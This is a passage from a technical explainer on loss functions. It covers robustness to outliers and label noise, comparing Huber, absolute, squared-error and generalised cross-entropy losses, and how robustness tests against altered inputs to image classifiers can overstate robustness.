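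With the Huber loss, the alignment rose from near 0 to near 1 once there were about 20 training examples per input number, which is 4,000 examples for inputs of length 200. With squared error, it stayed near 0 even at 80 examples per input number, the highest ratio tested. Squared error might still succeed with more data.

The cause lies in the first steps of training. The theory assumes small starting weights, so the network's output is close to zero and the slope of the loss depends only on the label. To a good approximation, each step then multiplies a hidden unit's weights by the matrix

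$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell'(0, y_i)\, x_i x_i^\top$$

where $\ell'(0, y_i)$ is the slope of the loss at a prediction of zero. Repeated multiplication strengthens the directions in which this matrix is largest. For squared error, the slope is proportional to the label, so $x_1$ stands out only if the label is correlated with $x_1^2$. For a normal variable $z$, the averages of $z^2$, $z^4$ and $z^6$ are 1, 3 and 15, so the average of $(z^4 - 6z^2 + 3)z^2$ is $15 - 18 + 3 = 0$. The correlation is exactly zero, and the matrix contains only noise.

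The 15 comes largely from rare inputs with very large labels. The Huber loss limits the slope for those labels, so the three terms no longer cancel, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand out from the other inputs. This limit is useful when large labels are wrong, but here every label is correct.

The Huber loss is not better in general. Zhang and colleagues point out that for any fixed loss, it is easy to construct a target that makes it fail in the same way. The target they used was designed to produce exact cancellation, which is probably rare in real data. Still, two losses with the same best prediction for every input can differ in whether gradient descent finds it from the available data.

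## Outliers and wrong labels in the training data

The Huber loss did better than squared error in Zhang and colleagues' experiment even though every label was correct. Peter Huber proposed this loss in 1964 for the more common case in which a few recorded values are wrong. The loss function determines how much those values can change the model, although it can't identify which values are wrong.

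### One corrupted value

Suppose a sensor returns the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, where the last is a fault, and a model has to predict one number for all five. Squared error gives the mean, 20, which is far from every reading. Absolute error gives the median, 3. The Huber loss treats a residual $r$ like squared error up to a threshold $\delta$ and like absolute error beyond it:

$$L_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|r| - \delta/2) & \text{if } |r| > \delta \end{cases}$$

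The slope of the Huber loss equals the residual in size up to the threshold $\delta$ and stays at $\delta$ beyond it. With $\delta = 5$, the four good readings contribute a total slope of $(f-1) + (f-2) + (f-3) + (f-4) = 4f - 10$ at prediction $f$, and the faulty reading contributes $-5$. The loss is lowest where these sum to zero, at $f = 3.75$. If the faulty reading were 900, it would still contribute $-5$, so the prediction would not change, while the mean would rise to 182.

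| Readings | Squared error | Absolute error | Huber, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 90 | 20 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 900 | 182 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 1, 2, 3, 900, 900 | 361.2 | 3 | 5.33 |
| 1, 2, 900, 900, 900 | 540.6 | 900 | 896.67 |

The influence of a reading is the change it causes in the prediction. The mean of the other four readings is 2.5. Under squared error, adding a fifth reading of $z$ moves the prediction by $(z - 2.5)/5$, which has no limit. Under the Huber loss, the fifth reading can move it by at most $5/4 = 1.25$. Statisticians define influence more formally as the change per unit of contamination when a very small share of the data is contaminated. Influence in this sense is proportional to the slope of the loss at the reading's residual. Introduction to Machine Learning's *Properties of Loss Functions*, a set of lecture slides, shows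 how quickly the losses diverge. At a residual of 50, squared error is 2,500, the Huber loss with a threshold of 5 is 237.5 and absolute error is 50.

When the shape parameter of Barron's loss is below 1, the slope shrinks again as the residual grows, so an extreme reading has almost no influence. But the loss is no longer convex, so training can stop at a poor local minimum.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that, if corrupted, can move the prediction arbitrarily far. For the mean, one bad reading is enough, however many good ones there are. The median and the Huber loss with a fixed threshold withstand two bad readings out of five but not three, as the last two rows of the table show. In large samples, their breakdown point is one half.

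This protection covers wrong labels but not wrong inputs. Suppose a clerk records the distance of the 6-euro taxi ride as 2,000 instead of 2 because the meter showed metres. The price that minimises the total absolute error then falls from 3.00 euros per kilometre to 0.003, because keeping it at 3.00 would give an error of 5,994 euros on that one ride. The Huber loss has the same weakness, since it limits the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction but not the input that multiplies that slope.

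### What a robust loss costs on clean data

If the data contain no mistakes and the noise is normally distributed, a robust loss needs more examples than squared error for the same precision. In a large sample, the variance of the median is $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ times that of the mean, so the median needs 57% more examples. The Huber loss with a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations needs only about 5% more than the mean. Under Laplace noise, which has more large errors, the mean needs twice as many examples as the median.

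The threshold is a hyperparameter that depends on the units. With a threshold of 100 instead of 5, the Huber prediction for the sensor would be 20 when the faulty reading is 90 and 27.5 when it is 900. A very small threshold makes the loss behave like absolute error.

A more serious problem is that an unusual label may be correct. On the busiest of the bakery's five Mondays, customers ordered 13 cakes. For these Mondays, the Huber loss with a threshold of 5 gives a prediction of 4.25 instead of the mean, 5. A flour order based on that prediction would be too small, even though the busy Monday's label was correct. The engineer therefore needs some reason to think that the extreme labels are mistakes before choosing a robust loss.

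### Wrong class labels and the symmetry condition

A wrong class label can't be far from the truth in the way a wrong number can, because there are only a few possible labels. But it can still do harm, because cross-entropy most heavily penalises confident predictions that contradict the label, even when the prediction is right and the label is wrong.

Label noise is uniform when every label has the same probability $\eta$ of being wrong and all the wrong classes are equally likely. It is class-conditional when the probabilities depend on the true class, as when annotators often label cats as dogs but never as lorries. Noise can also depend on the individual input, since people make more mistakes with blurred photographs.

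Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a simple condition under which uniform noise does no harm. They call a loss symmetric if its sum over all $k$ possible labels is the same constant $C$ for every prediction:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} L(f(x), j) = C$$

To see why this helps, take an example with true label $y$. The recorded label is correct with probability $1 - \eta$, and each wrong label occurs with probability $\eta/(k-1)$. By the symmetry condition, the losses for the wrong labels add up to $C - L(f(x), y)$. The expected loss on the recorded label is therefore

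$$(1-\eta)\,L(f(x), y) + \frac{\eta}{k-1}\big(C - L(f(x), y)\big) = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big) L(f(x), y) + \frac{\eta C}{k-1}$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor in front of the loss is $1 - 0.4 \times 10/9 = 0.56$ and the added constant is $0.044\,C$. Averaged over the data, the noisy risk is 0.56 times the clean risk plus a constant, so the model that minimises one also minimises the other. This holds for any data distribution and any set of models, including linear models, until the factor reaches zero. With ten classes, that happens at 90% noise, when all ten labels are equally likely whatever the true class and so contain no information about it.

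For class probabilities, the absolute error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the rest. If the recorded class has probability $p$, the error is $2 - 2p$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the total of the errors for each of ten possible labels is always $20 - 2 = 18$. The table compares this total with those of the other losses for two predictions.

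| Predicted probabilities | Absolute error | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each class | 18 | 9.0 | 23.0 |
| 0.91 for one class, 0.01 for each other | 18 | 16.3 | 41.5 |

Only absolute error is symmetric. The sum for squared error stays between 9 and 18, while the sum for cross-entropy has no upper limit. Ghosh and colleagues therefore expected squared error to be more robust than cross-entropy.

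The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Under 40% uniform noise, the best prediction for cross-entropy gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each of the other nine classes 0.044. The probabilities are wrong, but the predicted class is right, so a flexible model with unlimited data would make no additional mistakes. Real networks are trained on limited data and can memorise it. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère mention a 2017 experiment in which deep networks easily learned completely random labels (*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, 2026).

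A symmetric loss does not rule out memorisation either, since a network that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, has an absolute error of zero on the training set. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee for finite data applies only if the set of models has a small capacity relative to the number of examples, so any advantage of absolute error in a very large network must come partly from how training proceeds.

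Their experiments did show a large advantage. They trained networks on six data sets, corrupted only the training labels, and averaged the test accuracy over six runs. The table gives some of these accuracies in percent. Newswire is a collection of Reuters news stories in 46 topics.

| Data set and loss | No noise | 30% uniform | 60% uniform | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 99.4 | 91.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
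| MNIST, squared error | 99.2 | 98.7 | 97.7 | 85.1 |
| MNIST, absolute error | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 78.1 | 56.0 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | 80.7 | 70.3 | 52.6 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-10, absolute error | 78.1 | 70.1 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| Newswire, cross-entropy | 78.4 | 69.1 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Newswire, squared error | 79.2 | 66.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 |
| Newswire, absolute error | 80.8 | 75.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |

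Squared error was as robust as absolute error on CIFAR-10 but less robust than cross-entropy on news stories, so a bounded loss does not guarantee robustness.

The theory for class-conditional noise is weaker because it requires two conditions. Some model in the set must have an expected loss of exactly zero on correctly labelled data, and examples of each class must carry the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues call the first condition restrictive, and they designed their experiments to meet the second.

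### Why absolute error learns slowly

Absolute error resists wrong labels because it gives little weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong. Some of those examples have wrong labels, but others are just hard, and at the start of training nearly all of them are examples the model has not learned yet. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives the correct class a probability $p$ of about 0.01. Absolute error, written as $1 - p$, then has a slope of magnitude $p(1-p) = 0.0099$ with respect to that class's score, which is a hundredth of the slope of cross-entropy.

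Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, compared absolute error with cross-entropy on clean data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network trained with absolute error reached at most 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data. The same network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after 7 passes.

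They proposed a loss that lies between the two, with a parameter $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

The loss $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the labelled class, equals absolute error, $1 - p$, at $q = 1$ and approaches cross-entropy, $-\log p$, as $q$ approaches 0. The magnitude of its slope with respect to the score for that class is $p^q(1-p)$, so a larger $q$ gives less weight to examples whose labels the model assigns a low probability.

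| Probability of the recorded class | Cross-entropy | Generalised, $q = 0.7$ | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Generalised cross-entropy is nearly symmetric. With ten classes and $q = 0.7$, its sum over all labels always lies between 11.4 and 12.9. But unlike ordinary cross-entropy, it isn't a proper scoring rule. If 70% of a group of patients are ill, its expected value is lowest when the model predicts a 94% probability of illness for each patient.

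### How generalised cross-entropy performs

Zhang and Sabuncu corrupted the labels of three image collections and trained residual networks with $q = 0.7$. They also tested a truncated version of the loss, which is constant when the network gives the recorded class a probability of 0.5 or less, so those examples don't affect training. With an untrained network, truncation would exclude nearly every example, so they first trained on all the data and began removing examples only after 40 passes on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100.

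Another method in the comparison keeps cross-entropy but corrects it for the noise. It uses the rates at which each class is mislabelled as each other class to convert the predicted probabilities into probabilities of the recorded labels, then applies cross-entropy to those. The table below shows average test accuracy over five runs, in percent, with 40% noise. The last column uses the true noise rates, which an engineer would rarely know.

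| Data and type of noise | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Generalised | Truncated | Corrected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 81.9 | 67.0 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.2 | 9.0 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10, class-conditional | 80.1 | 45.5 | 76.7 | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, class-conditional | 42.7 | 8.2 | 47.2 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, class-conditional | 89.8 | 56.0 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 |

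For every loss, the researchers reported the accuracy at the point in training where validation accuracy was highest. This in effect gave cross-entropy the benefit of early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the wrong labels. The comparison is therefore fairer to cross-entropy, and the gains under uniform noise are still large, at 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100.

The validation labels contained the same noise as the training labels. Under uniform noise, this hardly matters, because the 0-1 loss is symmetric. With ten classes and 40% noise, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with 54% of the noisy labels, and a more accurate model agrees with more of them. The validation set can therefore show when to stop training, if it is large enough.

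Under class-conditional noise, the untruncated loss did worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at noise rates of 30% and 40%. Lorries were mislabelled as cars, deer as horses, and cats and dogs as each other. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network became confident in wrong labels because these classes look so similar, so a loss that weights examples by confidence couldn't separate correct labels from wrong ones. Correcting cross-entropy with the known noise rates helped much more than changing the loss. But when the researchers had to estimate the rates from the data, the corrected cross-entropy's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.8% to 34.4%, below that of ordinary cross-entropy.

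Without early stopping, the benefit of generalised cross-entropy can nearly disappear. In another experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, a smaller network trained for 100 passes reached a final accuracy of 64.8% with this loss, only slightly better than the 62.4% that earlier researchers had reported for cross-entropy. The final accuracy was 74.3% with absolute error and 79.1% with the truncated loss.

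### Convex losses in boosting

Label noise can also make a loss function fail without any memorisation. Boosting builds a classifier from many simple base classifiers, each of which maps an input to a number between −1 and 1. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the algorithm adjusts one weight at a time to lower a loss on the margins. AdaBoost, a widely used version, minimises $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. It often does badly on noisy data, and many researchers blamed the steepness of the exponential.

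*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proved that a gentler convex loss does not solve the problem of wrong labels. The theorem covers every convex loss that never increases with the margin, has a continuous slope that is negative at a margin of zero, and approaches zero at large margins. The exponential and logistic losses meet these conditions. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, which has a corner, or squared error, which rises again at large margins.

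For any such loss and any rate of random label flips between 0 and one half, there is a set of four examples that some weighted sum of two base classifiers classifies correctly, but the weights that minimise the loss on the noisy data get two of them wrong. Stopping the algorithm early does not help, whatever the number of rounds. Limiting the total size of the weights does not help either, although the proof for that case uses a different data set and an error rate just below one half.

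An example using the logistic loss with 20% label noise shows how this happens. All four data points have the true label $+1$, and the two numbers in each are the outputs of the two base classifiers.

| Example | Copies | Score with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.64 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 2 | −0.05 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1 | 0.73 |

The first base classifier alone gets every example right. But a fifth of the labels for the example (1, 0) are $-1$, so a large weight on the first classifier would raise the average loss, and the best weight is 1.64. This weight by itself gives the other three examples a score of only 0.08, although their ideal score is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Raising the second weight increases the score of the last example five times as fast as it decreases the score of the two copies in the middle row. The best second weight is 2.60, which puts both copies on the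 wrong side of zero. This gives an average loss of 0.615, compared with 0.628 for the best rule that uses only the first classifier, which makes no mistakes.

If the model could set each score separately, it would give all four examples a score of 1.39 and make no mistakes. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, therefore attribute the failure to restricting the model to weighted sums. They wrote a boosting algorithm that can also build decision trees and other models, and proved that with those models and the same kinds of convex loss, it learns the best predictor from Long and Servedio's noisy data. Long and Servedio's theorem also describes a worst case, because the four examples depend on the loss and the noise rate, so it does not imply that boosting fails on typical noisy data.

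A symmetric loss avoids this failure even with weighted sums. The unhinged loss, $1 - m$, is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. It is convex, and it is symmetric because its values for the two possible labels always add up to 2. With a limit on the size of the weights, minimising it classifies all four examples correctly at any noise rate below one half. However, *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a noise-free data set that a weighted sum can separate perfectly but on which minimising the unhinged loss misclassifies half the data. The minimising weights are proportional to the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels, and a few distant examples can dominate this average. On such data, the loss is robust only in the sense that label noise does not make the result any worse.

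Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions that include treating all classes alike, the only convex symmetric loss for several classes is the average score minus the score of the recorded class, up to a scale and a constant. A loss that is robust because it is symmetric must therefore be either this linear loss or a non-convex one. For boosting, *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, which uses a non-convex loss, copes with random label flips. Long and Servedio point to boosting algorithms that provably tolerate such noise by building branching programs instead of weighted sums.

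### Realistic noise and early stopping

Robust losses can delay the fitting of wrong labels without preventing it. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that accuracy with generalised cross-entropy and another robust loss rises quickly, then levels off or falls in several noisy settings as the network overfits. These losses may therefore need early stopping too. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) introduces Label Wave, which chooses when to stop by tracking changes in the network's predictions on the training data. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Label Wave gave better test accuracy than stopping with a validation set, both for cross-entropy and for methods designed for noisy labels, including a robust loss.

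There is less evidence on noise that depends on the input. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) describes a text-classification method that detects suspicious labels, replaces them using the language model GPT-4o, and trains on the result with reversed cross-entropy. Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that this loss is a multiple of absolute error. Replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 points under input-dependent noise, and by similar amounts under the other kinds. Reversed cross-entropy was consistently better, but the method had already cleaned the labels, so the comparison doesn't show how the loss would perform on the original ones.

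Robust losses are not always better than ordinary cross-entropy at finding wrong labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) compares losses by F1 score, which is high when a method finds most of the wrong labels and flags few correct ones. On MNIST with 10% of labels corrupted, generalised cross-entropy, a robust loss, scored 0.957 and ordinary cross-entropy scored 0.969. At 20%, both scored 0.975. The paper's own two losses did better, scoring up to 0.984, but its table shows them with the best parameter setting for each noise rate.

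It is therefore still unclear whether a robust loss beats early-stopped cross-entropy on realistic noise. In the clearest comparison so far, from 2018, the robust loss did better under uniform noise, but the result under class-conditional noise depended on the data set. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested their new losses on both natural and artificial label errors, and claim only "competitive performance" against earlier robust losses.

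An engineer with noisy labels should therefore include early-stopped cross-entropy in any comparison, but may gain more from checking a sample of labels by hand to estimate how often each class is mislabelled. Some errors remain a problem whichever of these losses the engineer chooses. For example, if 60% of the photographs of wolves in snow are labelled "dog", a flexible model trained on enough of them with any consistent loss will classify those wolves as dogs.

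## Whether a different ordinary loss helps against altered inputs

A robust loss limits the damage that wrong labels do during training, but the trained model may still fail on inputs that someone alters afterwards. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model give the wrong answer. Unlike random noise, the change is chosen for that purpose. For images, researchers usually let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most a fixed amount, such as 2 or 8. They write these limits as 2/255 and 8/255 because networks receive the values rescaled to between 0 and 1. People can hardly see such changes.

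### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are tied. A change causes a correctly classified input to be misclassified only if it moves the input across this boundary, so any change smaller than the input's distance to the boundary leaves the classification correct.

In a linear model with score $s = w \cdot x + b$, the score changes fastest in the direction of the weights. A step of length $r$ in that direction changes the score by $r\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a correctly classified input with label $y$, the distance to the boundary is therefore the margin divided by the weight norm:

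$$\text{distance} = \frac{sy}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The clinic's model $2x - 1$ gives the ill patient with $x = 1$ a margin of 1, and her distance from the boundary is $1/2$. The model $20x - 10$ gives her a margin of 10, but her distance is $10/20$, which is still $1/2$. Her cross-entropy falls from 0.313 to 0.00005, yet the diagnosis still changes if her measurement drops by more than $1/2$. A different loss can therefore help against altered inputs only if it moves the boundary rather than just enlarging the scores.

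Different losses move the boundary to different places, but neither cross-entropy nor squared error always does better. Cross-entropy did better for the clinic's four patients, where its boundary approaches 0.5, compared with 2 for squared error. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite for a two-layer network. With the same architecture, training algorithm and data, cross-entropy consistently left a much smaller distance between the data and the boundary than squared error did. This finding is consistent with the proof by Soudry and colleagues that cross-entropy maximises the smallest margin, because the proof concerns linear models trained for a very long time.

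The number of inputs explains why deliberate changes are so much more harmful than noise. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear model gives each of them a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If every number changes by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the changes add up and the score falls by 2.4. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.04. The ratio of the deliberate effect to the random one is $\sqrt{3072}$, about 55. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares the two kinds of change for linear classifiers and proves a limit on the robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers.

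### A theorem about squared error

Hu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a network trained with squared error keeps its decision boundary at least a distance $C$ from every input that can occur, and $C$ does not shrink as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The probability that the network makes no mistakes on new data approaches 1 as $n$ increases and the network gets wider.

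The theorem requires that every input has only one possible label and that a gap separates the two classes, although the border between them may be arbitrarily complicated. The inputs must lie on a sphere, and their density must be neither zero nor unlimited anywhere the classes extend. The network has one hidden layer, which must be extremely wide, and gradient descent trains only the weights of that layer. The complexity of the trained network must stay below a limit that does not depend on $n$.

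The robustness result depends largely on the last condition. Squared error pulls the scores towards $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. If a score is 1 at some input and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, it can't reach zero within a distance of $1/4$. Hu and colleagues remark that a fixed limit on this rate of change could replace their complexity condition. But with such a limit, any loss that produces scores of at least 1 with the correct sign would keep the boundary away from the data. The theorem therefore shows that squared error can give a robust classifier, but it doesn't show that squared error does better than cross-entropy.

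The theorem doesn't give a value for $C$ either, and the guarantee is weaker when the limit is on the change to each pixel. If an image is at a distance $C$ from the boundary, a change that crosses it must alter at least one of the $d$ pixel values by at least $C/\sqrt{d}$, which is about $C/55$ for a CIFAR-10 image. (The paper mistakenly multiplies by $\sqrt{d}$ in this inequality instead of dividing.)

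Hu and colleagues illustrated the theorem with two interlocking spirals, using 100 training points for each. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 500 units and used validation data to choose the strength of the weight penalty for each loss. In almost all the examples shown, squared error gave a smoother boundary that was further from the points, and made fewer errors on new data, than cross-entropy did. Cross-entropy did better with the penalty than without it.

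### Results on photographs

They then trained standard image networks with each loss, five times per setting, and measured accuracy on altered test images. For squared error, they used simplex coding, in which each class's target is a vector and all the targets are equally far apart.

A common test is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps to raise some loss while keeping the change to each pixel within the limit. AutoAttack is a stronger set of four tests, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly in all four. The table gives accuracies in percent.

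| Data, network and loss | Unaltered | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, cross-entropy | 95.2 | 8.8 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, squared error | 95.0 | 30.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, cross-entropy | 93.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, squared error | 95.0 | 37.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 0 |
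| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 79.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, squared error | 78.9 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0 |

Squared error has a large lead in robustness under PGD, but with ResNet-18 that lead falls from 22 points to 1.4 under AutoAttack. The remaining lead is larger than the variation between runs, so the loss did have some effect, but a network that fails on 96% of slightly altered images is of little use where someone might tamper with the inputs. Hu and colleagues describe these networks as far from robust. At 4/255, no network in the study classified more than 0.2% of images correctly under AutoAttack.

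Random noise did much less harm. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about 13 times the limit of 2/255, ResNet-18 still classified 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with either loss. At 0.2, its accuracy was 70.2% with squared error and 69.7% with cross-entropy. The difference was larger for the Wide ResNet, which scored 60.9% with squared error and 56.6% with cross-entropy, though squared error was already 1 point ahead on unaltered images. Squared error led at every noise level for all four combinations of data and network, usually by a small amount.

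The study also found that squared error gave better calibration than cross-entropy on unaltered images. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.0 point with squared error and 2.8 with cross-entropy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 6.8 and 9.4 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues converted the squared-error scores into probabilities with the formula that fits the training targets, which avoids the artificial underconfidence that softmax caused in Hui and colleagues' experiments. They also proved that, for one wide hidden layer and under similar conditions, these probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. However, the guaranteed error falls only in proportion to $n^{-1/(4d-2)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of inputs, so with three inputs, halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples.

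### How a test can overstate robustness

Because the 0-1 loss has no slope, testers search for harmful changes by maximising a surrogate loss. If a search finds no harmful change, there may be none, or the surrogate may have pointed the search in the wrong direction. Measured accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low, provided that the changes tested stay within the allowed limit.

Squared error is a poor surrogate when searching for changes that cause mistakes. Suppose an image has the label $+1$ and a score of 1.2, and the allowed changes can move the score by up to 1.5 either way. Lowering it to −0.3 would cause a mistake and give a squared error of $1.3^2 = 1.69$. Raising it to 2.7 would give a larger squared error, $1.7^2 = 2.89$, but leave the answer correct. A search that maximises squared error would therefore choose the harmless change. Hu and colleagues recognised this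 problem and tried other surrogates. Most of their PGD results come from a version of cross-entropy that worked better. They suggest that squared error's weakness as a surrogate may be an advantage in defence, but it only hinders searches that maximise squared error and does not move the model's decision boundary.

Cross-entropy can also fail as a surrogate, because its slope shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the correct class's score is 200 above the others, the slope is about $10^{-86}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The search then has no direction to follow, even if the image is very close to the boundary. Multiplying all the weights of a linear model by a large number can produce such scores without changing any image's distance from the boundary.

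A tester can reduce the risk by using several different searches. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends designing each model's test with full knowledge of how the model works, and counting the worst result for each image. Suppose there are four images, and one search causes mistakes on images 1 and 2 and another on images 3 and 4. Each search alone gives an accuracy of 50%, but the true accuracy is zero. AutoAttack counts results this way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks that the searches have converged, and variety of methods.

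Some drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is normal. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an adversarially trained network kept most of its measured robustness, scoring 51.3% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255. By contrast, the accuracy of the Wide ResNet that Hu and colleagues trained with squared error fell from 37.5% to 5.4% at 2/255. Robustness claims that predate AutoAttack therefore need particular caution. For example, *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reported that training with squared error and different targets made image classifiers more robust.

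### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

The risk of a misleading test is greatest when a new training loss produces unusual scores. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss:

$$L(z, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_y\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, called features, and $\mu_y$ is a fixed centre for class $y$. The engineer places the centres before training, all at the same distance from the origin and with the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. After training, the network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre. For ten classes, this arrangement matches simplex coding except in scale, so the loss is closely related to the squared error that Hu and colleagues tested.

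Pang and colleagues argued that cross-entropy lets the features of a class spread out because it depends only on differences between scores. Their loss gathers the features of each class around one point. Earlier work had suggested that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones, and Pang and colleagues hoped to make better use of the available data by forming dense clusters.

Their results on CIFAR-10 looked strong. At 8/255, accuracy under a 50-step PGD test was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy, and accuracy on unaltered images barely fell. They also ran a gradient-free search. As they made it more thorough, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36% under a 10-step PGD test, and they took this agreement as evidence that the robustness was real.

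Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested the method and reduced its accuracy to below 0.5% with input changes of about the same size. The network's highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which made cross-entropy a very poor surrogate for the attack to optimise. They replaced it with a loss that matched how the network chooses a class, and searched for each wrong class separately.

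Tramèr and colleagues write that the original tests were standard ones based on cross-entropy, but Pang and colleagues describe adapting them to the new loss. Even if Pang and colleagues are right, the agreement between the two searches proved little, because both were adapted to the same loss. Comparing them could reveal unreliable gradients but not an unsuitable loss.

The case was not unusual, as Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences of various kinds and found every one substantially less accurate against altered inputs than claimed. They recommend testing with a consistent loss, one for which a higher value always corresponds to a stronger test. They also argue that no automatic procedure can replace a test designed for the particular model, so even accuracy measured with AutoAttack may be too high.

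### Losses that target the distance directly

If tolerance depends on the distance to the boundary, an engineer could put that distance into the loss. Deep networks have no exact formula for it, but an estimate for an image $x$ is

$$R(x) = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, $z_j$ is the highest score of any other class, and the denominator measures how fast the gap between them changes as the image changes. For a linear model, the estimate is exact. A method that Elsayed and colleagues published in 2018 adds a penalty of $\max(0, \gamma - R)$ to cross-entropy, so that every training image closer to the boundary than a chosen distance $\gamma$ raises the loss.

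*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compared a simplified version of this method with DyART, a more elaborate one from 2023. DyART searches for the nearest point on an approximate boundary, uses an exponential penalty that emphasises the smallest distances, and calculates how the distance depends on the network's weights. Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simple method to see which ones mattered. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and tested it at 8/255. The table uses one test, an improved version of PGD based on cross-entropy, which is also one of the four tests in AutoAttack. Accuracies are in percent.

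| Training loss | Unaltered | Single test | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.2 | 0 | 0 |
| With distance penalty | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| With distance penalty, after a period of ordinary training | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| The same, with a heavily weighted exponential penalty | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

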